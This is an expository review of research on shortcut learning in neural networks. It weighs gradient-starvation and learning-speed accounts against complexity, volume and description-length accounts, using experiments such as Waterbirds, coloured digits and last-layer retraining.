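*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models this noise as a game between training examples. It assumes that the network already contains one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the core cue. An example's strategy is to direct most of its gradient at one of the two, and its payoff is how much its loss falls after an update. In the next round, more examples adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, and a few switch at random.

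The error on an example falls most when the other examples in its batch train the same cue, so there are two stable outcomes, one where all the examples train the shortcut and one where they all train the core cue. Once the shortcut subnetwork is trained enough, error would fall more if all the examples trained the core cue, because the shortcut has less error left to remove. But if only one example trains the core cue while most still train the shortcut, the error on that example falls little.

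Li and colleagues prove that the batch size can decide between the outcomes:

- With full batches, and under certain limits on how far each subnetwork has trained, all the examples end up on the shortcut strategy. Every payoff depends on the average over the whole data set, so a small group on the core strategy cannot benefit from its own agreement.
- With small random batches and enough data, all the examples end up on the core strategy, provided that agreement on it pays more. Some batches happen to contain many examples with the core strategy, and these do well.

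More noise in the gradient reduces the shortcut's final advantage, while enough noise in the inputs increases it. Li and colleagues represent input noise as a gradual weakening of the useful signal that trains each subnetwork, as the network learns to fit the noise instead. If that signal fades before the core cue has caught up, the shortcut's early lead becomes permanent.

One test of the theory used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label was whether the digit was below 5, and colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. On clean images, the network learned colour first and came to rely more on the digit later. Adding noise to the images preserved the reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it. With a batch size of 128, the gradients of individual examples ended up grouped by digit, whereas after full-batch training they were still grouped by colour. Both networks classified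 the training data perfectly.

The difference in ordinary test accuracy was small, at 98.1% against 97.1%. Smaller batches also mean more weight updates in each pass through the data, which would help a delayed cue catch up even if noise had no effect. The theory is limited because it uses squared error, which leaves out the factor q from cross-entropy, and because it assumes that a core subnetwork exists, which complete starvation would prevent. It is most useful here for explaining why two training runs with the same data and cues could end differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports a related benefit from larger steps, for tasks in which the core cue is perfect and the shortcut has exceptions.

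### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give the most direct evidence that networks often learn the neglected cue, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks in the usual way, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small data set containing every combination of label and shortcut equally often. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the new layer could only change how much weight each existing feature received.

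Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it classifies worst. In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on this data set from 46.9% to 88.3%.

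On Waterbirds, the logit for a complete picture was also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network processed the two cues almost independently and added the results, as the linear two-cue model does.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could have learned to recognise birds there. That earlier training accounts for most of the result on Waterbirds. A new last layer on top of the ImageNet network reached 88.7%, even though the earlier layers had not been trained on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%, though Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is very few for training a network from scratch. CelebA is better evidence against complete starvation, because worst-group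 accuracy there rose from 39.8% to 85.0% even from random weights.

#### A control for features the network did not learn

Decoding also has a weakness, because a new linear classifier may find useful information in features the network developed for a different purpose. For instance, a detector for the strokes of one digit also responds to other digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core cue, which was either one of two digits that are harder to tell apart, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. All the networks started from random weights. As a control, they trained a network on the top halves alone and then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. The rest of the network had been trained without the core cue, but the new layer still reached 92.5%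 on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles.

When the shortcut matched the label in every training picture, networks trained on both halves scored 0% on the worst group. On the clothes and the vehicles, retraining recovered the core cue about as well as in the control, so there is no sign that those networks had learned anything about it. On the digits, retraining did clearly better than the control, at 99% against about 92%. When the shortcut was right on 99% or 95% of the pictures, retraining beat the control on all three tasks and nearly matched a network trained on the core cue alone.

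When agreement drops from 100% to 99%, the network therefore goes from mostly failing to learn the core cue to learning it well. Starvation predicts this sensitivity, because the gradient left for the core cue has a positive floor as soon as there are exceptions. A complexity explanation can also account for it, because the simplest function that fits the data ignores the core cue when the shortcut is perfect, but the shortcut alone no longer fits once there are exceptions.

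Coloured digits give a similar picture across more levels of correlation. There were five classes, each a pair of digits with its own usual colour:

| Colour agrees with the class on | Worst-group accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

The experiment had no control network trained on colour alone, so some of the 77.3% in the final row may come from features that happen to respond to shapes. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that the network learned the digits even with a perfect shortcut.

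#### What recovery means for starvation

Later work supports the view that ordinary training often learns the core cue but gives it too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the loss of the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the worst-group method. After they retrained the last layer of each network, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. The worst-group method had therefore improved how the network used its features, not the features themselves. Most of these networks were pretrained on other data, so the comparison is weaker evidence about whether a network can learn the features while a shortcut is present.

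Recovery is also incomplete on harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues trained networks from limited data on two cues of similar difficulty. On the staircase version, accuracy on the core cue was about 78% with the shortcut present in training and 88% without it. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the lower figure to only 81%. On pictures that combined cats or dogs with trucks or cars, retraining raised accuracy from 69% to about 78%, compared with 85% without the shortcut. The lost accuracy was due partly to the last layer and partly to features that the network had failed to develop.

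These results rule out the claim that a faster cue always prevents a network from learning a slower one, but gradient starvation could still occur in the last layer. In the linear two-cue model, the faster cue delayed learning of the slower one even though both were available as inputs from the start. That model would predict a core cue that is decodable but has a small output weight.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give a reason to doubt that this explains the standard benchmarks. They found that retraining helps mainly because the new data are better balanced. When the new data had the same imbalance as the original training set, a new last layer was no better than the old one. The new layer started with both cues represented and had no early training to overcome, but it relied on the shortcut just as much. Qiu and colleagues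 improved results by retraining on unbalanced data, but they added a strong penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and their core cue predicted the label perfectly.

The core cue in real photographs is rarely perfect, since a bird may be blurred or half hidden. The background then carries information that the bird does not, and even the best classifier for the unbalanced data would use it. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a related limit on the earlier layers, which in its theory learn the core cue under ordinary training only if that cue predicts the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. Some reliance on shortcuts in natural data may therefore come from how well each cue predicts the label, and would remain even if both cues were equally simple and equally fast to learn.

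## Complexity explanations and how complexity is measured

According to the strongest form of the complexity explanation, simple functions take up far more of the weight space than complex ones, so almost any method that fits the training data will end at a simple function, even if it doesn't use gradients. Several experiments support this account, but some measure complexity by training networks, so their results may also reflect learning speed.

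### Why random weights compute simple functions

Let P(f) be the parameter-space volume of a function f, the share of weight settings that compute it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a bound from algorithmic information theory to this share:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the description length of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. The largest possible volume therefore falls exponentially as the description gets longer.

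The bound follows from a coding argument. A short program can contain the architecture and compute the probability P(f) that random weights produce each function f. An efficient code then gives f a code word of about −log₂ P(f) bits. For example, if a thousandth of all weight settings produce f, the program plus about ten bits is enough to describe it. A function with no short description must therefore be rare.

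The argument does not work in reverse, since a simple function could be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the volumes directly in a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

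The frequencies closely fitted a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), which gives the most common function about 1% of the weight space. If all functions were equally likely, its share would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how far a standard compression method can shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. Frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

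Suppose that a is 1, the colour rule's description is 20 bits shorter than the shape rule's, and both functions are about as common as the bound allows. Then about a million times as many weight settings compute the colour rule as the shape rule. Both rules fit the training data, so a method that picked fitting weights at random would almost never pick the shape rule.

To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent behaves roughly like a random pick from the weights that fit the training data. They tested this assumption on the small Boolean network. They measured how often two optimizers found particular functions, then estimated how often randomly picked weights that fit the data would compute the same functions. The measured and estimated frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter, but the researchers say the question needs much more work.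 Experiments that sample networks without gradient descent test the assumption more directly.

Gradient descent and random picking give different results in the linear two-cue model. Random picking draws w₁ and w₂ from the same normal distribution. The weights fit the data if 2w₁ + w₂ is positive, and they follow cue 1 on the conflict test if 2w₁ − w₂ is positive. Of the settings that fit, 70% follow cue 1 and 30% follow cue 2. Gradient descent that starts from zero follows cue 1 every time. With the smaller steps for w₁ described earlier, it follows cue 2 every time, even though the shares of fitting settings are still 70% and 30%.

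Volume also differs from description length in this model. If cue 1 were ten times as large as cue 2, 94% of the fitting settings would follow cue 1, compared with 50% if the cues were the same size. The rule "answer 1 if the cue is positive" is equally short whatever the size of the cues. Fading the colours in a set of images could therefore reduce the volume of the colour rule, just as it increases the weight norm.

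### Equally predictive cues of different complexity

Scimeca and colleagues applied the volume argument to shortcut learning, using their diagonal training design with colour, shape, scale and orientation as the four cues. They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image.

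All three architectures strongly preferred colour, and the fully connected network and the transformer used no other cue. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking changed little over ten random initialisations, and when Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue, scale took its place. One would expect this consistency from a fixed ranking of functions, but also if all three architectures learn the same cue fastest.

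To estimate each cue's complexity, they trained versions of ResNet20 with different widths to classify the drawings by that cue alone. The estimate is the number of parameters in the smallest version with a training error below 1%. They also compared what they call basins of attraction, the regions of weight space from which training leads to reliance on a given cue.

| Cue | Parameters in the smallest successful network | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by basin size |
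|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The ranking by network size matches the preferences exactly. However, a small network may fail to reach 1% error either because no setting of its weights computes the rule or because gradient descent does not find one that does. Only the first reason concerns the complexity of the function. None of the networks that Scimeca and colleagues tried reached 1% error on orientation, so the figure for orientation may partly reflect how hard it is to learn by gradient descent. If cues that are hard to learn in a narrow network are also slow to learn in a wide one, the speed explanation predicts the same ranking.

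To measure a basin, they trained a network on drawings in which only one cue predicted the label, so that it relied on that cue. They then shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it for 50 epochs on drawings in which all the cues agreed. Networks that had relied on colour returned to colour even after large shifts. Networks that had relied on another cue increasingly moved to colour as the shift grew.

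Scimeca and colleagues take these distances as a sign that colour solutions occupy more of the weight space. But a cue's basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to that cue, and this need not be the same as the set of weights that compute it. In the linear two-cue model, unlimited training leads to cue 1 from every starting point, so the basin of cue 1 is the whole weight space, although only 70% of the fitting weights follow cue 1. The speed explanation also predicts the drift to colour. A large shift damages the network's existing rule, so errors return, and the network removes them with whichever cue it learns fastest.

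In another test, they found a curved path in weight space between a network that relied on colour and one that relied on orientation. Every network on the path classified the training drawings almost perfectly, so reliance had to switch from one cue to the other somewhere along it. Colour dominated until close to the orientation end. This test comes closer to measuring volume, because it examines the intermediate networks without retraining each one. However, it samples only one curve, chosen by an optimizer, in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

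Scimeca and colleagues found a weaker pattern in photographs of faces, where the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age. None of these cues could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test faces, so the networks were probably also using another property that nobody had labelled.

### Networks that ignore all but the simplest cue

Shah and colleagues measure a cue's complexity without training a network. They call one cue simpler than another if a decision boundary with fewer straight pieces can classify the data perfectly using that cue alone. A linear cue is a number that is positive in one class and negative in the other, so one threshold separates them. In a "slab" cue, the classes occupy alternating intervals along the number line, so five intervals require four thresholds and seven require six.

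In one of their data sets, each example had one linear cue and 49 five-interval cues, all of which predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks used only the linear cue. So did a wide fully connected network when there were 249 five-interval cues. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy using the five-interval cues, so those cues were not too hard to learn.

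When one cue had five intervals and many others had seven, the networks used only the five-interval cue, so the preferred cue did not have to be linear. Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

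The networks used the simplest cue even when it was the least accurate. In another data set, a linear rule classified only 95% of the examples correctly, while each seven-interval cue classified all of them correctly. The networks still did not use the seven-interval cues, and their accuracy on new data was about 95%. A broad search over combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

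A simple ranking of cues does not explain this result, because the linear rule alone does not fit the training data. The networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9% training accuracy, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. The complexity explanation therefore works only if a linear rule plus a list of exceptions is simpler than a seven-interval rule. The speed explanation works only if the networks memorised the exceptions before they could learn the seven-interval rule.

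Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Each input contains a linear cue, a three-interval cue and d − 2 noise values. After a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the network classifies new data almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear cue are at least about √d times as large as those on the three-interval cue.

The proof concerns learning speed as much as complexity. The three-interval cue is 0 in one class and either −1 or 1 in the other, so its average is zero in both classes. At the start of training, it therefore has little effect on the direction in which a neuron's weight changes, whereas the linear cue affects it immediately. The theorem derives the preference for a simple cue from these early steps of training, without ranking functions by volume or description length.

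The result also fits poorly with a preference for wide margins between the inputs and the decision boundary. A classifier that averaged over all 50 cues would have a much wider margin than one that used only the linear cue, and would therefore be more robust to small changes in the input, but the trained networks did not learn the averaging classifier.

### How the amount of data can change the choice

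The volume argument ranks functions that fit the data, but it does not directly say when a network should give up a simple, imperfect cue for a complex, accurate one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* proposes a formula for this trade-off. Imagine sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. One can first send a model p, which takes L(p) bits, and then use the model's predictions to send the labels more cheaply. If the second part costs an average of ℓ(p) bits per label, the total for N examples is

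L(p) + N · ℓ(p).

The theory is that a trained network uses the cue for which this total is lowest. A complex core cue replaces a simple shortcut when

N = (L_core − L_shortcut)/(ℓ_shortcut − ℓ_core).

Suppose the core model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut model but predicts every label correctly. If the shortcut is right on 90% of examples, encoding each label with it takes 0.47 bits, so the core model gives the shorter total description after about 2,130 examples. If the shortcut is right on 99%, each label takes 0.081 bits and the core model needs about 12,400 examples to give the shorter description. If the shortcut is always right, the shortcut model gives the shorter description however much data there is.

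The paper reports a test on coloured handwritten digits, in which the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit always gave the right label and the colour gave it 75% of the time. The theory predicts that networks will use colour on small data sets and the digit on large ones.

In the other setting, the digit predicted the correct label only 85% of the time, and a strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of up to 200 arbitrary patterns. In one group of these "watermarks", red meant that the label was 1, and in the other group, green did. Colour alone therefore carried no information about the label, but a network that memorised the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. The theory predicts that more data will eventually make a network switch from using the digit to using the watermarks, and it would then fail on images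 with new patterns.

Networks with two hidden layers of 256 units behaved as predicted. Making a cue less accurate made the networks switch away from it earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The main difference was that the networks switched gradually, while the formula predicts a sudden change. The formula also considers only models that each use a separate set of cues, although a real network can combine them.

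A pure speed account predicts changes in the same directions. On a small data set, a network can memorise the few exceptions to colour before it has learned the digits, and memorising them removes the remaining gradient. A larger data set has more exceptions. Memorising more items takes longer, as Nguyen and Reddy found in their transformers, so the network has time to learn the digits. A less accurate shortcut also leaves more exceptions, so the switch comes sooner. A larger set of watermarks takes longer to learn, so that switch comes later.

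The stopping rule may also have contributed. Training ended after three passes through the data without an improvement larger than a small threshold. With 640 examples and batches of 64, three passes take only 30 steps. Runs on small data sets may therefore have stopped on a plateau, before the network began to learn the slower cue.

The speed account has no formula for the number of examples at which the switch occurs, so the accuracy of the compression formula is impressive. But how much that accuracy supports complexity over speed depends on the source of the L(p) values, which come from learning curves.

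### Why prequential code length is the area under a learning curve

Prequential coding is a way to send labels without ever sending a model. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs and agree on a network, its initial weights and a training procedure. For each label in turn:

1. Both train the network on the labels the receiver already has.
2. The network gives a probability p to the correct next label.
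3. The sender encodes that label in −log₂ p bits, the length that an efficient code assigns to an event of probability p.
4. The receiver decodes the label and adds it to the training data.

The receiver can follow every step because both sides repeat the same training. The total length of the message is

−log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p_N,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to label i after training on the labels before it. Each term is the cross-entropy loss on a new example, measured in bits. Plotting these losses against the number of examples gives a learning curve, and the sum is the area under it.

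Suppose there are six labels, and one network learns from images in which colour predicts the label, while another learns from images in which only shape predicts it.

| Label | Probability, colour | Bits | Probability, shape | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.000 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.322 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.074 | 60% | 0.737 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.014 | 75% | 0.415 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.014 | 90% | 0.152 |
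| 6 | 99% | 0.014 | 99% | 0.014 |
| Total | | 1.44 | | 3.32 |

Both networks end with 99% confidence. If they had been that confident from the start, the six labels would have taken 0.09 bits to encode. The remaining bits, 1.35 for colour and 3.23 for shape, are the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses this area as its estimate of L(p), so that "a simple model is one that can be learned quickly".

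Shape counts as more complex in this example only because the network needed more examples to learn it. The correlation of 0.976 therefore shows that learning curves measured on one cue at a time can predict which cue the network uses when both are present. Nguyen and Reddy offer the same kind of evidence for a race between circuits. The correlation does not show that complexity affects the outcome apart from learning speed.

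Prequential coding gives a real description of the data, and often a very short one. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculated how many bits several methods need to send the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Without a model, the labels take 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network's weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take more than 8.6 million bits. Variational coding, which sends the weights only approximately, took about 22,000 bits, and prequential coding took 4,100. The estimated complexity of a trained network thus depends heavily on the choice of code.

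Code length also depends on the training procedure. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Blier and Ollivier obtained different code lengths from the same basic architecture with and without batch normalization and altered copies of the training images. A network can also add a lot to the code length early on, because it overfits when it has few examples. One network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 photographs, but needed 5,000 before its total code length fell below that of guessing. Its early mistakes lengthened the code without reflecting anything about the final function.

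A short prequential code is therefore good evidence that a function is simple, but a long one is weak evidence that it is complex. Parity, for example, is easy to describe but can be very hard for a network to learn.

Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the area above the final loss measures the information in the trained weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make this more precise by proving that, for networks that fit the training labels almost perfectly, the expected area is at least the description length of those weights. The area can be much larger, so a slowly learned function may still have a short description.

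The description length in the theorem depends on the training algorithm. The more often the algorithm produces a set of weights, the shorter their code, so changing the optimizer can change which solution counts as simple. On two sets of small photographs, the area had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the networks' generalization error. This supports using the area to measure how well networks generalize, but gives no reason to treat it as independent of learning speed.

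### Volume as the learning curve of a different learner

Parameter-space volume has a similar formula. We can begin with all possible weight settings and go through the labels one at a time, discarding the settings that get each label wrong. The share kept at each step is the probability that the settings left from the previous steps assign to that label. Multiplying these shares gives the share of all settings that fit every label.

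If the colour column in the table above listed these surviving shares, their product would be 0.37, so 37% of all weight settings would fit the six labels. The shape column gives 10%. Taking −log₂ of the two volumes gives 1.44 and 3.32 bits, the same totals as before. Volume is therefore also determined by the area under a learning curve. But this learner averages the answers of every weight setting that still fits and never takes a gradient step.

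Statisticians call the product the marginal likelihood. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) use it to connect complexity with training speed, which they define as the number of examples a model needs before it predicts well. In linear models and infinitely wide networks, suitable gradient training can produce random samples from the weights that fit the data. They prove that the losses of such samples along the learning curve give a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. They only conjecture a similar connection for ordinary networks.

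Their experiments on ordinary networks also bear on reliance. They trained several architectures together on pictures of clothing, using a weighted sum of their outputs. Architectures with lower test error when trained alone received larger weights, and the sum of an architecture's training losses correlated strongly with its test loss. Within a single network, units with lower summed loss also tended to get larger weights in the last layer. The speed explanation would predict this, but a unit can have a low summed loss because it is more accurate throughout training rather than accurate sooner.

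The area under a learning curve also depends on where the curve starts, so it can differ from learning speed in the usual sense. Suppose a network gives the first label a probability of 2% and each later label 99%. It has learned the task after one example, but its six labels take 5.72 bits to encode, more than those of the slow shape network in the table. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) makes this objection to the marginal likelihood and proposes leaving out the first terms of the sum. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that a model that takes more steps to converge can have the higher marginal likelihood if its first prediction is better.

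### Learning from few examples or in few steps

Gradient starvation depends on how many training steps a network needs to learn a cue. Prequential coding counts examples instead, and the two counts can differ if the network trains for many steps on each set of examples.

Suppose we train the same linear model on each cue separately, to convergence after every new example. One example is then enough to learn either cue, because all the examples follow the same rule. Encoding the first label takes one bit and encoding the rest takes almost none, so the two cues have the same prequential code length. But the model learns cue 1 four times as fast as cue 2, measured in steps. A network trained on both cues relies mainly on cue 1, which we could not have predicted from the code lengths.

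This difference disappears if the network takes a fixed number of steps for each new example. With small steps, cue 1's summed loss before reaching any given level of confidence is then exactly a quarter of cue 2's.

Studies that use large amounts of data often train a network on each example only once. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a form of prequential coding in which the network updates its weights once after each example. With only one pass through the data, the loss on each new batch is the code length of that batch. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore estimates a model's description length from the area between its training curve and its final loss, but describes this estimate as crude and not rigorous. Complexity measured this way is the same as learning speed measured in training steps, apart from the effects of the starting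 loss and the shape of the curve.

The table compares the measures with learning speed in this sense, when a network trains on one cue alone.

| Measure of complexity | Does measuring it require training? | Can it disagree with learning speed in steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Description length in a fixed language, or number of boundary pieces | No | Yes, because it ignores the training procedure |
| Parameter-space volume, estimated from random weights | No | Yes, because it does not depend on the optimizer |
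| Smallest weight norm that fits the data | Not in principle | Yes, for example if the optimizer uses different step sizes for different weights |
| Smallest network that reaches a low error | Yes | Yes, but a failure to train can look like complexity |
| Size of the basin of attraction | Yes | Yes, but it describes where training leads, which is what both explanations are trying to predict |
| Prequential code length, with training to convergence | Yes | Yes, if a cue needs few examples but many steps, or the reverse |
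| Prequential code length, with one pass through the data | Yes | Hardly, unless the curves start at different losses or cross |
| Time that gradient training takes to learn the function, as in Qiu and colleagues | Yes | No, because it is learning speed |

Only the first three measures are fully independent of the training process, so the complexity explanation is most likely to make a distinct prediction when it uses one of them. Testing that prediction requires two cues where the one the measure ranks as simpler is learned more slowly. Description length, for example, doesn't determine learning time. A parity and a staircase function of d values both have short descriptions, but the time a network needs to learn them grows exponentially with d for the parity and only polynomially for the staircase.

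## Experiments that separate speed from complexity

To separate learning speed from complexity, an experiment needs two cues that predict the same output equally well, a count of the steps the network takes to learn each cue alone, and a measure of complexity that does not depend on training. The experimenter then varies either speed or complexity while holding the other fixed, and measures how much the network relies on each cue when the two predict different outputs. Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and how to interpret the others depends on which conditions they lack.

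### Patterns and symbols

In a typical confounded case, the cue the network prefers is both simpler and faster to learn. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, drew black-and-white images in three classes, each with two cues. One cue was a scatter of 27 pixels, either spread evenly over the image or gathered in the centre or a corner. The other was three small symbols in random positions, of which one, two or three were plus signs and the rest were crosses. They trained fully connected networks on images with both cues, then tested them on images with only one.

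A network with 100 hidden neurons classified 96.2% of the pattern-only images correctly but only 33.3% of the symbol-only images, which is no better than guessing. Networks trained on images with a single cue needed about 95 epochs to learn the pattern and 849 to learn the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that a network learns whichever solution takes fewer iterations, which is the speed explanation.

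However, they define a cue's complexity as the number of iterations needed to learn it, so their experiment cannot separate complexity from speed. The pattern is probably also simpler by measures that do not involve training. A weighted sum of pixels can mostly tell the centre from a corner, whereas a fully connected network needs a separate detector for a plus sign in each position.

Training on both cues ended after about 46 epochs, so the networks may have had too little time to learn the symbols. A second experiment makes this unlikely. Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of the images a pattern from the wrong class. Networks trained on the altered dataset classified 85% of the symbol-only images correctly after only about 70 epochs. They learned the symbols because the pattern no longer matched the class in every image. Both explanations predict this, as they do for other shortcuts with exceptions.

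### Short rules that are slow to learn, and long rules that are fast

The parities described earlier have short descriptions but are slow to learn. Suppose each input is a list of 32 values, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the parity (the product) of four of them. There are 35,960 ways to choose the four values, so specifying the rule takes about 15 bits.

Gradient descent gets very little information about which four values matter. At the start of training, when every logit is near zero, the label affects the gradient of a weight w only through the average of y · ∂z/∂w, which is the correlation between the label and the weight's effect on the logit. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so if we scale ∂z/∂w to have an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all 35,960 four-value parities add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore at most √(1/35,960),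 or about 0.005. If the label were one of the 32 values, the same calculation would give 0.18.

A linear rule with random weights is the opposite case. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all 32 values. Only about one in 2¹⁵⁹ such rules agrees with a given one on 99% of inputs, so even an approximate description takes about 160 bits, or five per weight. But with enough data, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives all 32 weights almost exactly the right proportions.

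| Rule for the label | Bits needed to specify it | Typical correlation at the start, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 32 values | 5 | 0.18 |
| Parity of 4 values | 15 | 0.005 |
| Parity of 16 values | 29 | 0.00004 |
| Random weights on all 32 values | About 160, allowing 1% errors | 0.14 |

The parity of four values is also easy to learn if we count examples instead of steps. About 20 random examples normally rule out every other parity of four values, so a learner that tried all 35,960 would find the right one. The random linear rule needs far more examples, because each label supplies at most one of the rule's 160 bits.

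An experiment could combine the two kinds of cue by putting a four-value parity on one half of the input and a random linear rule on the other, with both always giving the correct label. The parity has the shorter description, but the linear rule is learned faster. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. LaBonte and Muthukumar paired a parity of two values with a single input value, and Shah and colleagues paired linear cues with cues that needed several thresholds. In both cases, the preferred cue was simpler and also had an advantage early in training.

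If the network chose the linear rule, as seems likely, that would count against description length but not against every measure of complexity. In a linear model with normally distributed weights, a random linear rule occupies as much parameter-space volume as a rule that uses one input, because every direction in weight space is equally likely. The two rules also need roughly the same weight norm. An experiment has to change how the network learns to test speed against volume or weight norm.

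### The same rule at different sizes

Changing the size of a cue can alter its learning speed without altering its description. Hermann and colleagues built data sets to do this. Each example has a shortcut value and a core value, drawn from bell curves centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes. The sign of the core value matches the label 90% of the time. They multiply each value by a size and by a random direction in 100 dimensions, then add the two results to form the input. Both cues are therefore linear rules with random weights and have equally long descriptions.

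Their standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU neurons and trained on 3,200 examples with squared error. They tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the core and shortcut values, many of them conflicting, and measured its bias as how much more it relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the larger one. The networks were still clearly biased towards the shortcut when it was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large as the core cue. The best classifier for those data gives the core value about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut value.

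Deeper networks had a stronger bias at the 64-fold setting. This fits the earlier calculation, in which extra layers multiply a faster cue's lead even without nonlinear neurons. When the cues were equally predictive but differed 32-fold in size, networks with ReLU or tanh neurons were more biased than networks with linear neurons.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures. Each picture contained a circle and a square in random positions, and the colour of each object was a cue. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, relied more on the circle's colour as the circle's area grew. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

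They also changed photographs from the Waterbirds data set. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, or when the researchers removed parts of the background, took the colour out of the background or added noise to it. But removing parts of the background also removes information, so these results are weaker evidence about size alone.

#### Why the linear networks were not biased

In the linear two-cue model from earlier sections, a cue twice as large contributes four times as much to the output. Yet the linear networks of Hermann and colleagues showed little bias even when one cue was much larger. The results differ because their cues make separate errors, while the cues in the two-cue model always agree.

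Suppose cue 1 has size 2 and cue 2 has size 1, and we train a linear model with squared error. When both cues predict the label perfectly, training ends with cue 1 contributing 0.8 and cue 2 contributing 0.2, as before.

If each cue also has independent noise, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the cue's size, the model again reaches contributions of about 0.8 and 0.2 by time 1. But averaging two noisy cues gives better predictions than relying mainly on one, so some gradient remains, and the contributions slowly even out until they are almost equal by about time 200. The loss now has a single minimum, and the size of a cue affects only how long the model takes to reach it.

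A linear network therefore also learns a larger cue faster, but this advantage does not last if the slower cue can correct the larger cue's errors. It lasts only if the network finds another way to remove those errors or training stops early. A deep ReLU network can bend its decision boundary around individual exceptions, which may be one reason the nonlinear networks stayed biased.

Hermann and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the neural tangent kernel of very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a₁ and a₂ be the sizes of the cues, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distances of their class averages from zero, which are larger for more predictive cues. They measure how the network's predictions change when one cue is rescaled slightly, and compare the sensitivity to each cue. In the linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In the ReLU network they differ by a positive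 multiple of

(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²).

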